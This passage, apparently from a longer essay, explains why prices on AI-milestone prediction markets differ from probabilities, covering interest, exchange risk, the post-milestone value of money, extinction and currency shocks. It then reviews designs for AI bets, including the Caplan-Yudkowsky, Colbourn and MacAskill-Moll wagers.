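A bet won in 2030 pays out only if the exchange still exists. Suppose an exchange has a 1% chance each year of collapsing and paying its customers nothing. A contract certain to win a dollar in five years is then worth 78 cents instead of 82 if the exchange pays no interest, and about 93 cents instead of 97.5 if it pays 3.5%. Interest at the same rate as a safe bond compensates traders for the wait but not for this risk.

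Even if traders avoid a total loss, a state could force them out of their positions early, at whatever price they can get. PYMNTS's *Polymarket Taps Circle to Support Dollar-Denominated Settlements* (2026) reported that Nevada had temporarily banned Polymarket from offering its contracts to residents. The wider dispute over whether the exchanges are running illegal gambling businesses is unresolved. Polymarket's traders also depend on USDC, a digital token meant to be worth a dollar, because the exchange holds their stakes in it. In February 2026 Polymarket said it would switch from a copy of the token on another network to the original, which affiliates of its issuer, Circle, redeem for dollars. The switch should reduce the risk but doesn't remove it.

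### Manifold's loans

Manifold's play money earns no interest and can't buy bonds, but users who wait for a payout give up the chance to bet that money on other questions. A good forecaster can increase it much faster than 4% a year that way. For someone who could earn 20% a year on quicker questions, a sure payout of 100 units in five years is worth only 40 today. The price of an impossible event could therefore stay as high as 60% without giving this person a reason to bet against it.

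In June 2022, a discussion on Astral Codex Ten covered a question about whether Manifold would ever be worth $1 billion. Someone speaking for Manifold agreed that long-term markets can be inaccurate because it isn't worth locking up money for ten years, and suggested loans as a possible solution.

The site can lend a trader back part of the stake in an open position. The trader can bet that play money elsewhere and repays it when the question settles. Suppose Manifold lent back 80% without interest, and a trader could earn 20% a year elsewhere. If the trader paid 77 units for the sure payout of 100, they would get about 62 back at once, so only 15 would be tied up. After five years they would repay the 62 and keep 38, which is what 15 units would have grown to at 20% a year. The trader would therefore pay up to 77 for the sure payout instead of 40, and the price of an impossible event could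 be no higher than 23%. Loans reduce the distortion considerably, but they don't eliminate it for a trader with such high returns elsewhere.

A real-money exchange would find this harder to copy, because a trader could lose the borrowed money on other bets and be unable to repay it. Manifold can cover that loss by creating more play money, but an exchange that lends dollars must require collateral or accept real losses.

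The formula also applies to Manifold's 89% price for American unemployment staying at or below 18% in February 2029. A trader certain of this in April 2026 could buy at 89 and collect 100 less than three years later, a return of about 4% a year. Most active traders could probably earn a higher return on questions that settle next month.

### Which deadlines can be read directly?

If a trader wants a 4% annual return and the exchange pays no interest, a price is consistent with a range of probabilities about 1 percentage point wide when the payout is three months away, 4 points at one year, 8 at two years, 22 at five and 48 at ten. If the exchange pays 3.5% interest, the range is only 2.5 points wide at five years and 5 at ten.

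Prices of contracts that settle within a year need almost no correction for the wait, except when they are close to 0 or 100 cents. A contract that pays no interest and has a year to run can trade at 3 cents even if the event can't happen. This seriously limits the use of such prices for unlikely AI milestones, where the reader may want to know whether the chance is 0.1% or 3%.

When the payout is one to two years away, the price is still a fair guide if an error of a few percentage points doesn't matter. For longer waits, its reliability depends on the exchange's terms. The price of a 2030 contract that pays no interest gives only a broad range of probabilities, and subtracting one price from another to build a timeline increases the uncertainty. Subtracting the April prices gives a 44 − 26 = 18% chance of an announcement in 2028 or 2029, but if the contracts paid no interest, the same prices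 would be consistent with any probability from about 7% to 30%.

If collateral earns interest and patient traders set the price, the wait adds only about a point of error in either direction to Kalshi's 2030 price. The spread is then a bigger concern, and so is the chance that a dollar will be worth more or less after the milestone than before it. No interest rate on collateral can fix that second problem. For contracts that run ten years or more, even a small gap between the exchange's rate and what traders could earn elsewhere adds up, so a chain of shorter contracts may work better.

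## What if a dollar is worth more or less once the milestone is reached?

Even on an exchange that charges no fees and pays full interest, a contract that pays $1 if AI reaches a milestone could cost 11 cents when every trader thinks the milestone has a 20% chance. This could happen if traders expect a dollar to be worth half as much to them once the milestone is reached, because the contract pays only then.

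The relative dollar value, k, measures this effect. It is the worth to a trader of one more dollar if AI reaches the milestone, divided by the worth of one more dollar if it doesn't. Suppose a trader with money on an exchange gives the milestone a probability of p and can buy one Yes for q dollars. If the milestone comes, they gain 1 − q dollars, each worth k to them. If it doesn't, they lose q dollars, each worth 1. The bet is exactly fair to them when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

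pk(1 − q) = (1 − p)q

Solving for q gives the highest price they will pay:

q = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

Someone who knows the price and has an estimate of k can work backwards to the probability:

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

The formula is easier to remember in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds implied by the price are k times the trader's own odds.

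If p is 20%, the price is 20 cents when k is 1, 11 cents when k is 0.5 and 33 cents when k is 2. If k is 0, the price is zero however likely the milestone is. If the price is 10 cents and k is 0.25, the implied probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90), or about 31%. These figures hold only for small bets, because a large bet changes k by changing how rich the trader will be in each world.

In finance, q has long been called a "risk-neutral" probability, the probability at which someone who didn't mind risk would find the price fair. *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) uses this term for the price of an event contract. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the general formula. The risk-neutral probability of an outcome is the trader's probability for it times the value of an extra dollar in that outcome, divided by the sum of these products over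 all outcomes so that the results add up to one. With two outcomes, this is the formula above.

For many contracts k is 1 and the distinction doesn't matter. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) gives the example of a bet on whether the number of sunspots in some period will be odd or even, which has no connection with anyone's wealth. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists risk neutrality among the strong assumptions under which a price equals a probability. For advanced AI, risk neutrality may not be enough, because a trader who doesn't mind risk will still pay more for dollars that buy twice as much, and nothing for dollars that arrive after the trader's death.

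### What goes into k

The first part of k is purchasing power. If AI halves the price of everything a trader buys, each dollar buys twice as much, which doubles k. Prices might not fall that far, since central banks try to keep them rising slowly and could create more money in response. Some things could also become more expensive, so a trader who wants to buy a house near the sea may not benefit much from cheap software and robots.

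The second part is the trader's own wealth. Under logarithmic utility, as in the textbook model of prices, the worth of extra spending is inversely proportional to consumption, so someone who consumes three times as much values it a third as much. If consumption triples and prices halve, then

k = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

and a trader who gives the milestone a 20% chance will pay 14 cents for the contract instead of 20.

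This result depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Economists often assume that its value is inversely proportional to consumption raised to a power γ, with γ = 1 for logarithmic utility. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) estimated γ by comparing people's stated beliefs with market prices. A γ of 1 or 2 best fitted beliefs about the stock market to option prices, while a γ of 5 best fitted beliefs about American football games to betting prices. The paper warned that this was not a robust way to measure attitudes to risk. If consumption triples and prices halve, as in the example, a γ of 2 gives a k of 0.22 and a price of about 5 cents, while a γ of 5 gives a price of a fifth of a cent. The same belief in a 20% chance can therefore produce almost any price below 14 cents, depending on γ, which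 economists can't measure well.

Arguably, k would fall less than this, because AI might create new things to buy, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, and people who can buy them may want extra money as much as ever. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* considered this argument but still guessed that faster growth would make extra consumption worth less, and that most investors who foresaw the growth would expect this. That seems right for a tripling of income, but it is harder to judge for the far larger changes that some people expect, because nobody knows what would be for sale.

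Survival is the third part. If a trader thinks there is a 10% chance that the milestone will kill them before they can spend the money, k falls by 10%. This alone lowers a 20-cent price only to 18.4 cents, so an ordinary level of fear has little effect. For fear alone to lower it to 11 cents, the trader would have to put the chance of being killed at 50%.

A winner who dies soon after the payout can still spend the money first. But someone with 30 years of savings and one year to live already has more than they can easily use, so an extra dollar probably matters little to them.

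Finally, a winner gets the full value of a bet only if the exchange pays, its currency holds its value, and the courts let the winner keep the money. The effect on k depends on how much more likely these conditions are to fail if AI reaches the milestone. The risk that an exchange goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons affects both sides equally, so it doesn't change k. But k would fall if a government responded to mass unemployment by taxing away most investment gains, or if it closed the exchanges in an emergency.

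These parts multiply if they are independent. If the trader whose k was 2/3 also sees a 90% chance of survival and an 80% chance that the exchange pays and the law protects the winnings, k falls to 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.48. The trader will then pay just under 11 cents for a contract on an event with a 20% chance.

Most people are unsure which of several futures would follow the milestone, so their k is an average over those futures. This average can be surprising, because a few bad futures can dominate it. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility expects a 90% chance that the milestone triples their consumption and a 10% chance that it cuts it to a tenth, with prices unchanged. An extra dollar would be worth a third as much in the good case and ten times as much in the bad one, so

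k = 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.3

This person will probably become rich if the milestone comes, yet will pay more than 20 cents for a 20% chance of it.

### Whose k sets the price?

Two people who agree completely about AI can still want to trade. A shareholder with most of their money in AI companies might have $900,000 if the milestone isn't reached and $1.8 million if it is. A worker who would lose their job to AI if the milestone is reached might have $50,000 in savings and future earnings in that case, and $100,000 otherwise. With logarithmic utility, the shareholder's k is 0.5 and the worker's is 2.

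Suppose a shareholder and a worker both give the milestone a 20% chance. The shareholder will sell a Yes contract for anything above 11 cents, since they will have plenty of money if they have to pay out. The worker will pay up to 33 cents for one, since it insures them against losing their job. If the price is 20 cents, both gain from the trade, although they have the same information and opinions.

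The textbook model leaves out the possibility that a dollar is worth more or less once the milestone is reached. Wolfers and Zitzewitz derive the model's wealth-weighted average by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet. They write that this assumption removes any "hedging motive". In the terms used here, it sets every trader's k to 1.

If we relax that condition but keep the rest of the model, the k that sets the price for traders who agree on the probability is their combined wealth without the milestone divided by their combined wealth with it. For the shareholder and the worker, that is $1 million / $1.85 million, or 0.54, which gives a price of about 12 cents. This is close to the price the shareholder would accept, because the shareholder has most of the money.

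The worker would have to spend about $14,600 on some 123,000 contracts to reach that price, and would end up richer with the milestone than without it. Hardly anyone bets that much on an AI contract. When people bet much smaller amounts, the shareholder's k stays near 0.5 and the worker's near 2, so the price depends on which of them trades. It could settle anywhere between 11 and 33 cents even though everyone believes the milestone has a 20% chance.

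Someone reading the price as a forecast therefore needs to know the traders' k, not their own, and no exchange publishes anything that would help estimate it. The people who follow AI closely enough to bet on it probably include many who own AI shares, whose k is low, and many programmers who worry about their jobs, whose k is high, and quite a few must be both. An engineer at an AI company may hold millions of dollars in its shares and also expect its models to replace them, so it isn't obvious whether that engineer's k is above or below 1.

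### Extinction

If the milestone kills everyone, k is zero, so no one should pay anything for a contract that pays out if it happens. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that a person who bets Yes on human extinction can never win, while a person who bets No might profit. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the end of the world, noted in Econlib (2017) that he couldn't collect if the world ended, whatever the cause.

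It is tempting to think that a contract on an earlier, survivable milestone would get round this. Traders could bet on an announcement of AGI, say, and their fear of what comes next would show up somewhere in the price. It wouldn't show up in a form that anyone could read. Consider two investors with very different beliefs, to whom a dollar is worth the same in every future where people survive:

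| | Investor A | Investor B |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the milestone and people survive | 20% | 10% |
| AI reaches the milestone and everyone dies | 0% | 50% |
| AI doesn't reach the milestone | 80% | 40% |
| Total chance of the milestone | 20% | 60% |
| Highest price for a Yes | 20 cents | 20 cents |

Investor A thinks the milestone has a 20% chance of being reached. Investor B thinks it has a 60% chance, made up of a 50% chance that it is reached and humans go extinct and a 10% chance that it is reached and people survive. But B can only gain or lose money if people survive, and in those futures B's odds are 10 to 40, the same as A's 20 to 80. A market of investors like B would therefore show the same price as a market of investors like A.

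Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that this is true of financial assets in general. They use the standard result that an asset's price today is the expected value of M × Y. Y is what the asset pays at some future date, and M, the stochastic discount factor, is how much a payment in that particular future is worth to investors now. Economists normally assume that M is always above zero, since otherwise investors could get for free a payment that is sometimes positive. But M would be zero after extinction if living investors place no value on payments that nobody is left to receive.

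Let s be the probability that M is above zero. Futures where M is zero add nothing to the expected value, so the price of an asset is

s × (the expected value of M × Y in futures where M is above zero)

Dividing the price of this asset by the price of another that pays on the same date cancels s, which appears in both prices. The ratio depends only on beliefs about the futures in which money still has value. The price of an event contract is such a ratio, because it is the price of a dollar paid if the milestone is reached divided by the price of a dollar paid for certain on the same date. The price of one company's shares relative to another's is also such a ratio, if we count only what the shares pay on a given date. These ratios need not change even if investors become twice as worried about extinction.

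Extinction could still lower the price of every future payment compared with money today, since s multiplies all of them. This is why economists look for signs of it in interest rates. But Andrews and Farboodi point out that M would also be zero in a post-scarcity economy, where everyone can already consume as much as they like. Even if prices revealed s perfectly, they would give only the combined probability of extinction and post-scarcity, so no set of prices can isolate the probability of extinction.

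#### Why extinction contracts don't trade at zero

People trade on extinction on Manifold at prices above zero. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* says these markets "trade more like opinion polls". People who buy Yes spend some play money to state a view. Those who could profit from No would wait a long time for the payout, so they have better uses for their funds.

An opinion poll may be informative, but it lacks the pressure that makes market prices consistent. A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct* noted that the price for extinction from any cause was lower than the price in another market for AI wiping out humanity. If both markets had the same deadline, these prices could not both be correct probabilities, because extinction by AI is one kind of extinction. The commenter suspected the conjunction fallacy, the common error of judging a specific event more likely than a general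 one that includes it.

Contracts on smaller disasters can at least pay out, but they are easy to misread. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* showed a 5% chance. One commenter objected that in most futures where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. That leaves traders betting on the much narrower case where AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold still settles questions, so a low price on this contract should not reassure someone who fears extinction.

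A disaster that people survive can also move k in the opposite direction. The survivors would be poorer, so an extra dollar would be worth more to them, as long as the exchange still paid. Andrews and Farboodi separate this case from extinction because an asset that keeps paying when most people are poor is especially valuable. A real-money contract on a moderate disaster could therefore trade above the disaster's probability while one on extinction traded at zero.

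### When the currency itself changes

Two episodes changed the value of currencies in which people had made bets. Because neither involved AI, they help distinguish the changes that affect k from those that don't.

In *harfe's Quick takes*, harfe (2024) warned Manifold users on 23 April 2024 to give their mana, the site's play money, to charity before 1 May, when the amount needed for a $1 donation would rise from 100 mana to 1,000. One reader of *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* gave $31.23 to the charity evaluator GiveWell and said it took about 30 seconds.

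Manifold's *Why pivot* explains that the company wasn't working as a business and wanted to offer cash prizes, which meant it would have to treat mana as a debt. Users had bought about $130,000 of mana, but the company was on course to pay out more than $500,000 in donations, most of it from a grant. Manifold denies that the change was a devaluation, because users could still donate everything at the old rate beforehand. This argument is weak for anyone whose mana was in bets that settled years later. Manifold seems to have recognised this, since it offered to make individual arrangements with users who couldn't sell large holdings in a week.

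Manifold also promised on the page not to change the rate again. By March 2025 it had closed the cash-prize scheme and gone back to play money. A user commenting on Manifold's *Mana should go out of the system to avoid inflation* said the rate had returned to 100 mana to the dollar.

The tenfold cut in the value of mana should have had little direct effect on Manifold's prices, because both Yes and No pay in mana. If mana loses 90% of its value whatever happens in AI, a winning bet on either side loses 90% of its value too, and k is unchanged. The deadline could still have moved prices, because users who wanted to donate had to sell their bets that week, whatever they thought of the questions.

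The second episode involved USDC, the digital token in which Polymarket holds its traders' stakes. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Circle, which issues USDC, had $3.3 billion of its reserves there (Schwartz, 2023, *Circle reveals it has $3.3 billion stuck at Silicon Valley Bank*). USDC fell from $1.00 at 11 p.m. on Friday to $0.88 at 7.30 the next morning (ETF Stream, *USDC stablecoin depegs 12% on SVB collapse*). The Federal Reserve (2025) compares such tokens to bank deposits and money-market funds, which are also vulnerable to runs.

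An AI contract in USDC lost 12% of its dollar value that weekend, whichever side the holder was on, so again k didn't change. But k did change for bets on USDC itself. Struct's *Will USDC repeg by March 31* records a contract that paid if the token stayed at 98 cents or above for six hours in a row before the end of the month. The contract drew 46 traders and $116,000 of trading. Orrery traces it to Polymarket.

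If Polymarket paid winners in USDC then, as it does now, a winning Yes paid in tokens worth about a dollar each, and a winning No paid in tokens still worth less. Suppose a trader thought recovery had a 50% chance and expected the token to stay at 88 cents otherwise. Their k was about 1/0.88, or 1.14, and they should have been willing to pay up to 53 cents for a Yes. A trader who gave the same 50% chance but expected the token to fall to 20 cents otherwise had a k of 5 and should have been willing to pay up to 83 cents. A price of 83 cents would have made recovery look very likely, even though the trader gave it only a 50% chance.

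The opposite error affects contracts on a future collapse. In April 2026, Orrery's *USDC depeg by December 31?* was priced at 3 cents. That price would imply a probability of 3.4% if traders expected USDC to fall to 88 cents, and 13% if they expected it to fall to 20 cents. Both figures are uncertain, because the wait until December alone could account for almost all of the 3-cent price.

An AI contract would have the same problem only if the milestone made the currency more likely to fail. One example might be a contract that pays in digital tokens if AI can break into well-defended computer systems. Such an AI could attack the software that the tokens depend on, so people who bet Yes could be paid in tokens that the milestone had made worthless.

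### Do ordinary AI contracts need this correction?

Most AI milestones don't change the value of a dollar much. If Google tops Arena's table at the end of December, almost nobody will be noticeably richer, poorer or less likely to survive. Let k be the value of a dollar to a trader if the milestone is reached, divided by its value if it isn't. When k is close to 1, the price differs from the probability by roughly p(1 − p)(k − 1). Even a trader with a lot of Google shares might have a k of 0.98, which moves the price by half a cent at most. Contracts on release dates and benchmark scores are much the same. For all these contracts, the spread between bid and ask is a bigger problem.

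The table shows the probability that a given price implies for several values of k, ignoring fees and the wait.

| Price | k = 0.25 | k = 2/3 | k = 0.9 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 11% | 4% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 10 cents | 31% | 14% | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| 44 cents | 76% | 54% | 47% | 44% | 28% |
| 80 cents | 94% | 86% | 82% | 80% | 67% |

An announcement of AGI is a harder case, because it doesn't by itself change what anyone's savings are worth. But k compares the futures in which the milestone happens with those in which it doesn't, whatever causes the difference between them. OpenAI is surely more likely to announce AGI by 2030 in a future where AI has already made many people richer or put many out of work. A k of 0.9 would raise the 44% from Kalshi's April price to 47%, a smaller adjustment than the 5-cent spread Octagon AI found on the same contract. A k of 2/3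 would raise it to 54%, making the announcement more likely than not.

The correction matters most for contracts on the economic effects themselves. Suppose a real-money exchange offered a contract on American unemployment passing 18% by February 2029, at the 11 cents that Manifold's price implies. Many buyers would want it as insurance, because they would need money badly if it paid. If their k were 2, the price would imply a probability of about 6%. The price of a contract on American output growing by more than 35% in three years would probably be too low as an estimate of the probability, since most buyers would be better off when it paid.

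Traders may simply ignore what a dollar will be worth after the milestone. Wolfers and Zitzewitz sketch a second model in which people trade for entertainment, agree on the probability, and want to lose as little as possible, so the price settles at that probability. They thought it might describe some low-stakes markets quite well. It seems to fit a small contract like Polymarket's on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2027, since few of its traders have probably worked out what a dollar would be worth to them afterwards. Manifold's extinction prices are further evidence that traders ignore this, because a trader who thought carefully about the payout would never buy Yes.

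If people trade that way, the price is closer to what they believe, which helps anyone who wants a forecast. Usually, when a price is wrong because traders are badly informed, a better-informed trader can profit by correcting it. That remedy doesn't apply here, because a shareholder with a k of 0.5 gains by selling a contract even when it trades at exactly the right probability, and each sale moves the price further from that probability.

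Such a shareholder can't insure much yet, because the AGI contracts draw too little trading to protect a fortune in AI shares. That could change if the exchanges attract the large investors they want. More money should make the prices of long-term AI contracts reflect more information and harder for a single trader to move. It would also bring in people who trade to insure themselves, and whose bets depend as much on what they own as on what they expect. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices usually stay within about a percentage point of the average belief when traders' opinions span ten points, but they assumed that nobody trades for insurance. With a k of 2/3, the gap between the price and a probability of 50% is ten points.

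## Can a bet on advanced AI be built to keep its value?

People who expect AI to kill everyone can still profit from a bet on it if the other side pays them up front. The bet between Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky works this way. Other designs change what the winner receives, when the contract settles, or who judges the forecasts. Each fixes part of the problem, and private bettors have tried several of them with real money.

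### Payment in advance

A 2012 Econlib article suggested that someone who expects disaster should ask a sceptic for $1 today and repay it with a good return if the disaster doesn't come. In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in a bet of this kind. According to the terms on Econlib, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for consumer prices, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. If Caplan dies, his heirs can collect, and if Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt if they inherit more than $200 from him.

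Let p be the probability that the world ends first, r the yearly interest rate after inflation, and T the wait in years. The bet breaks even when

sum paid = (1 − p) × repayment / (1 + r)^T

For $100 now and $200 in 13 years, this gives

p = 1 − 0.5 × (1 + r)^13

The break-even probability is 50% if r is zero, 35% if r is 2%, and about zero if r is 5.5%. Caplan gains on average if the true probability is below that, and Yudkowsky gains if it is above it. If r is 2%, a 20% chance that Yudkowsky never pays lowers Caplan's break-even probability from 35% to 19%.

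This calculation assumes that Caplan would otherwise have spent the $100 before the world ended. If he would instead have bought a bond, it would also be useless after extinction, so p doesn't affect the comparison, and he gains whenever the repayment exceeds what the bond would have paid. Caplan called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

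The terms don't reveal Yudkowsky's beliefs either. He wrote that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, so he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. He added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about the date.

In 2024 Vasco Grilo made a larger bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn, who fears that AI will soon kill everyone. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn or his heirs owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo expected his investments to earn 5% a year, so he needed to get back 60% of the promised sum to match that return, and he expected to get about 90%. He put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, so almost all the risk he saw was that Colbourn or his heirs would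 not pay.

One critic said Colbourn could have borrowed the money for less. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income, and that he wanted to show publicly how serious he was.

He was willing to bet up to $250,000 but struggled to find a way to guarantee repayment. He had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce a contract secured on his house. Escrow, where a third party holds the money until the bet settles, would defeat the purpose because he would have to lock up $20,000 to receive $10,000, leaving him with $10,000 less to use while the world lasts.

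In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) also announced a bet with Colbourn, paying him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 on 1 January 2030. With repayment due in under four years, the break-even probability of the world ending first is about 46% at a 2% interest rate, so the bet makes financial sense for Colbourn only if he is more pessimistic than Yudkowsky had to be.

### Payouts in shares, land or computing time

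Payment in advance helps the pessimist, but the sceptic may be repaid in a world where AI has made everyone rich and another $200 hardly matters. Adjusting for inflation can make this worse if prices fall. For the earlier trader, whose consumption triples while prices halve, k (the relative value of a dollar if AI reaches the milestone) is 2/3. An inflation-adjusted bet would pay half as many dollars, so the effective k would fall to 1/3. This trader would then pay at most 8 cents for a 20% chance of the payout, down from 14 cents.

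A bet can instead pay in something that gains value when AI does well. Let g be the asset's price if AI reaches the milestone, divided by its price if it doesn't. A unit of the asset is then worth k × g times as much to the trader if the milestone comes, and the most they will pay, as a share of the asset's own price, is

pkg / (pkg + 1 − p)

The table uses a p of 20% and a k of 0.5. The values of g are illustrations, not estimates.

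| Payout | g | k × g | Highest price, as a share of the asset's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1 | 0.5 | 11% |
| Land | 1.5 | 0.75 | 16% |
| World share fund | 2 | 1 | 20% |
| AI company shares | 6 | 3 | 43% |
| Computing time, if AI makes it scarce | 5 | 2.5 | 38% |
| Computing time, if AI makes it cheap | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% |

Every price in the table comes from the same belief in a 20% chance. Each price is a probability weighted by the asset's value in each future, and it equals the ordinary probability only when k × g is 1. A broad fund has the best chance of meeting that condition. If the world's wealth and the trader's consumption both triple, each unit of the fund is worth three times as much but, with logarithmic utility, extra wealth matters a third as much, so the two effects cancel. They don't cancel for a worker whose consumption halves while the fund doubles. That worker has a k ×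 g of 4 and would pay up to 50% for the same 20% chance.

Robin Hanson's *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* proposes a bet that pays out in assets. A seller would split a global fund of shares, bonds and property into two claims, one that becomes the fund if a specified event happens by a set date and another that becomes the fund if it doesn't. The event might be that the share of people in the labour force falls from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. Workers would buy the first claim as insurance, and investors would buy the second for a higher return. Because the two claims together make up the fund, their holders don't give up the fund's return while they wait.

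Hanson would estimate the probability of the event by dividing the price of the workers' claim by the price of the fund. That seems optimistic, since the workers who most need the insurance would pay more for the claim than the probability alone would justify. He writes that he has not yet persuaded anyone to pursue the plan and that regulations may forbid selling such claims to workers.

Hanson has made a private bet in shares, though, with Joshua Fox. Under the terms described in Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future*, the loser will pay whatever $3,000 invested in funds like the S&P 500 at the time of the bet is worth at settlement. Hanson wins if the first AGI to dominate humans is based on emulations of human brains, and Fox wins otherwise. "Dominate" means that such systems control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Either man can be paid only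 after AGI arrives, so a general fall in the value of money affects them equally. The bet therefore avoids much of the problem with k, but it doesn't help forecast when AGI will arrive, only which kind will come first.

No asset keeps its value if everybody dies. To get as close as possible, Hanson's *Refuge Markets* proposes that people trade tickets to a stocked shelter, perhaps in a mine, alongside tickets to a matching holiday resort. Both tickets could be valid only if a specified event had just happened, such as the United States and Russia breaking off relations. The resort ticket's price would rise with the chance of that event. The shelter ticket's price would also rise with the chance that the event would be followed by a disaster the shelter could help people survive. One reader objected that those in power would confiscate the tickets. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson answers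 that the scheme requires only a substantial chance that the shelter will honour the tickets. It is harder to say whether any shelter would help in an AI disaster.

### Chains of short contracts

*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes splitting a long contract into yearly ones so that traders wait no more than a year for a payout. A 2026 contract would pay according to the price of the 2027 contract, which would pay according to the price of the 2028 contract, and so on until the last one settles on the event.

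However, the distortion in the last contract's price carries over to the earlier contracts in the chain. If a safe bond pays 4% and the exchange pays no interest, a Yes on an impossible event can trade as high as 3.8 cents with a year left, and the No as low as 96.2 cents. The previous contract settles at these prices, so its No will pay 96.2 cents in a year and is worth 92.5 cents now. Its Yes can therefore trade as high as 7.5 cents. For the first contract in a five-year chain, the limit is 17.8 cents, the same as for a single five-year contract. A commenter on the proposal predicted this drift, with a No at 90% one year, 91% the next, and so on up to 100%.

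A low k for the last contract also lowers the prices of earlier contracts that settle on its price. If everyone thinks the chance is 20% but a k of 0.5 will hold the last contract at 11 cents, traders will pay only 11 cents for a contract that settles on that price.

Another version would settle each contract on whether the next one's price is above 50%. The commenter tested this on a die roll. The chance of a six is about 17%, so the last contract would trade well below 50% and every earlier one near zero.

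Someone who needs their money back within a year can take part through a chain, but they can also do so by selling an ordinary contract early. In both cases the trader profits only if the next price is closer to the truth. In *Arbitrage Chains*, Dow and Gorton (1994) analysed traders with short horizons and private news about a distant event. Such a trader buys on good news only if another informed trader is likely to push the price up before the first has to sell. Otherwise the price doesn't reflect the news until the event is close.

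Paying interest on positions is probably a better remedy for the wait. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) simulated markets with language models as traders. Extending the wait from four days to two years added only 0.72 percentage points of pricing bias, and interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Human traders may behave differently, but these results suggest that a chain would add a lot of complexity for little gain.

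Some researchers propose markets that pay out without checking the outcome. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) have forecasters report one after another. The process may stop at random after any report, and most forecasters are then paid by how well their forecasts match the last one. The last forecast stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen more information. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes a related method in which teams try to predict one another's answers, in the hope that the truth is the easiest answer to agree on.

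*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical of ordinary markets that settle on their own prices, because those prices are a bubble unsupported by any real outcome. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, in which researchers paid traders based on the final prices because the replications took too long. The traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their good forecasts don't show that a market would work without real results.

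### Contracts on earlier milestones

Contracts on benchmark scores or release dates usually settle while money still has its usual value, so k is close to 1. But the reader has to work out what the milestone implies about later events.

Suppose a contract on some milestone by 2028 costs 40 cents. One reader thinks transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if AI reaches the milestone and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Their forecast for 2035 is

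0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%

Another reader thinks the two chances are 30% and 20%, which gives a forecast of 24%. If the price rises to 60 cents, the first reader's forecast rises to 34% and the second's only to 26%. The market price doesn't show which reader is right, and a contract on the link between the milestone and transformative AI would pay out only after the value of money had changed.

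Fox suggests betting on things such as research funding or the price of computing power, but warns that trends in technology may have little to do with the extreme futures he cares about. A milestone closer to those futures is more relevant but moves k further from 1.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the compromise terms of a bet in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because growth is measured from that earlier peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The terms also count only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

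The odds imply a 20% chance that MacAskill wins. But someone on his side who expected money to be worth half as much to them after such growth would need a 33% chance of winning to break even. The stakes rise with consumer prices, which protects them from inflation but not from this drop in how much money is worth to the winner. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give $40,000 to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so what matters for MacAskill is how useful the money would be to that charity. Nobody put money in escrow, so the bettors rely on one another's reputations.

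Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet that covers dramatic economic change in either direction by the end of 2044. Money would probably be worth less to the winner after a boom and more after a collapse, so no single correction for its changed value would fit both.

### Negotiating a bet on an AI crash

A crash in the AI industry would leave money about as useful as it is now, but bettors still have to agree on what counts as one. Remmelt (2025), in *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, left the definition open when he offered in April to pay $3,125 if there was no crash within a year, in return for $25,000 if there was one. He called these odds 1:7, but the amounts give 1:8, with a break-even crash probability of 11%.

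Commenters on Remmelt's *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* doubted that a stranger would pay, and one thought such low odds made him look optimistic about AI. Another pointed out that people offering a bet will ask for the best terms they can get, whatever they believe. Remmelt had in fact guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year.

Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced the final terms in May. Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. A crash meant that at least two of these happened:

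- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion;
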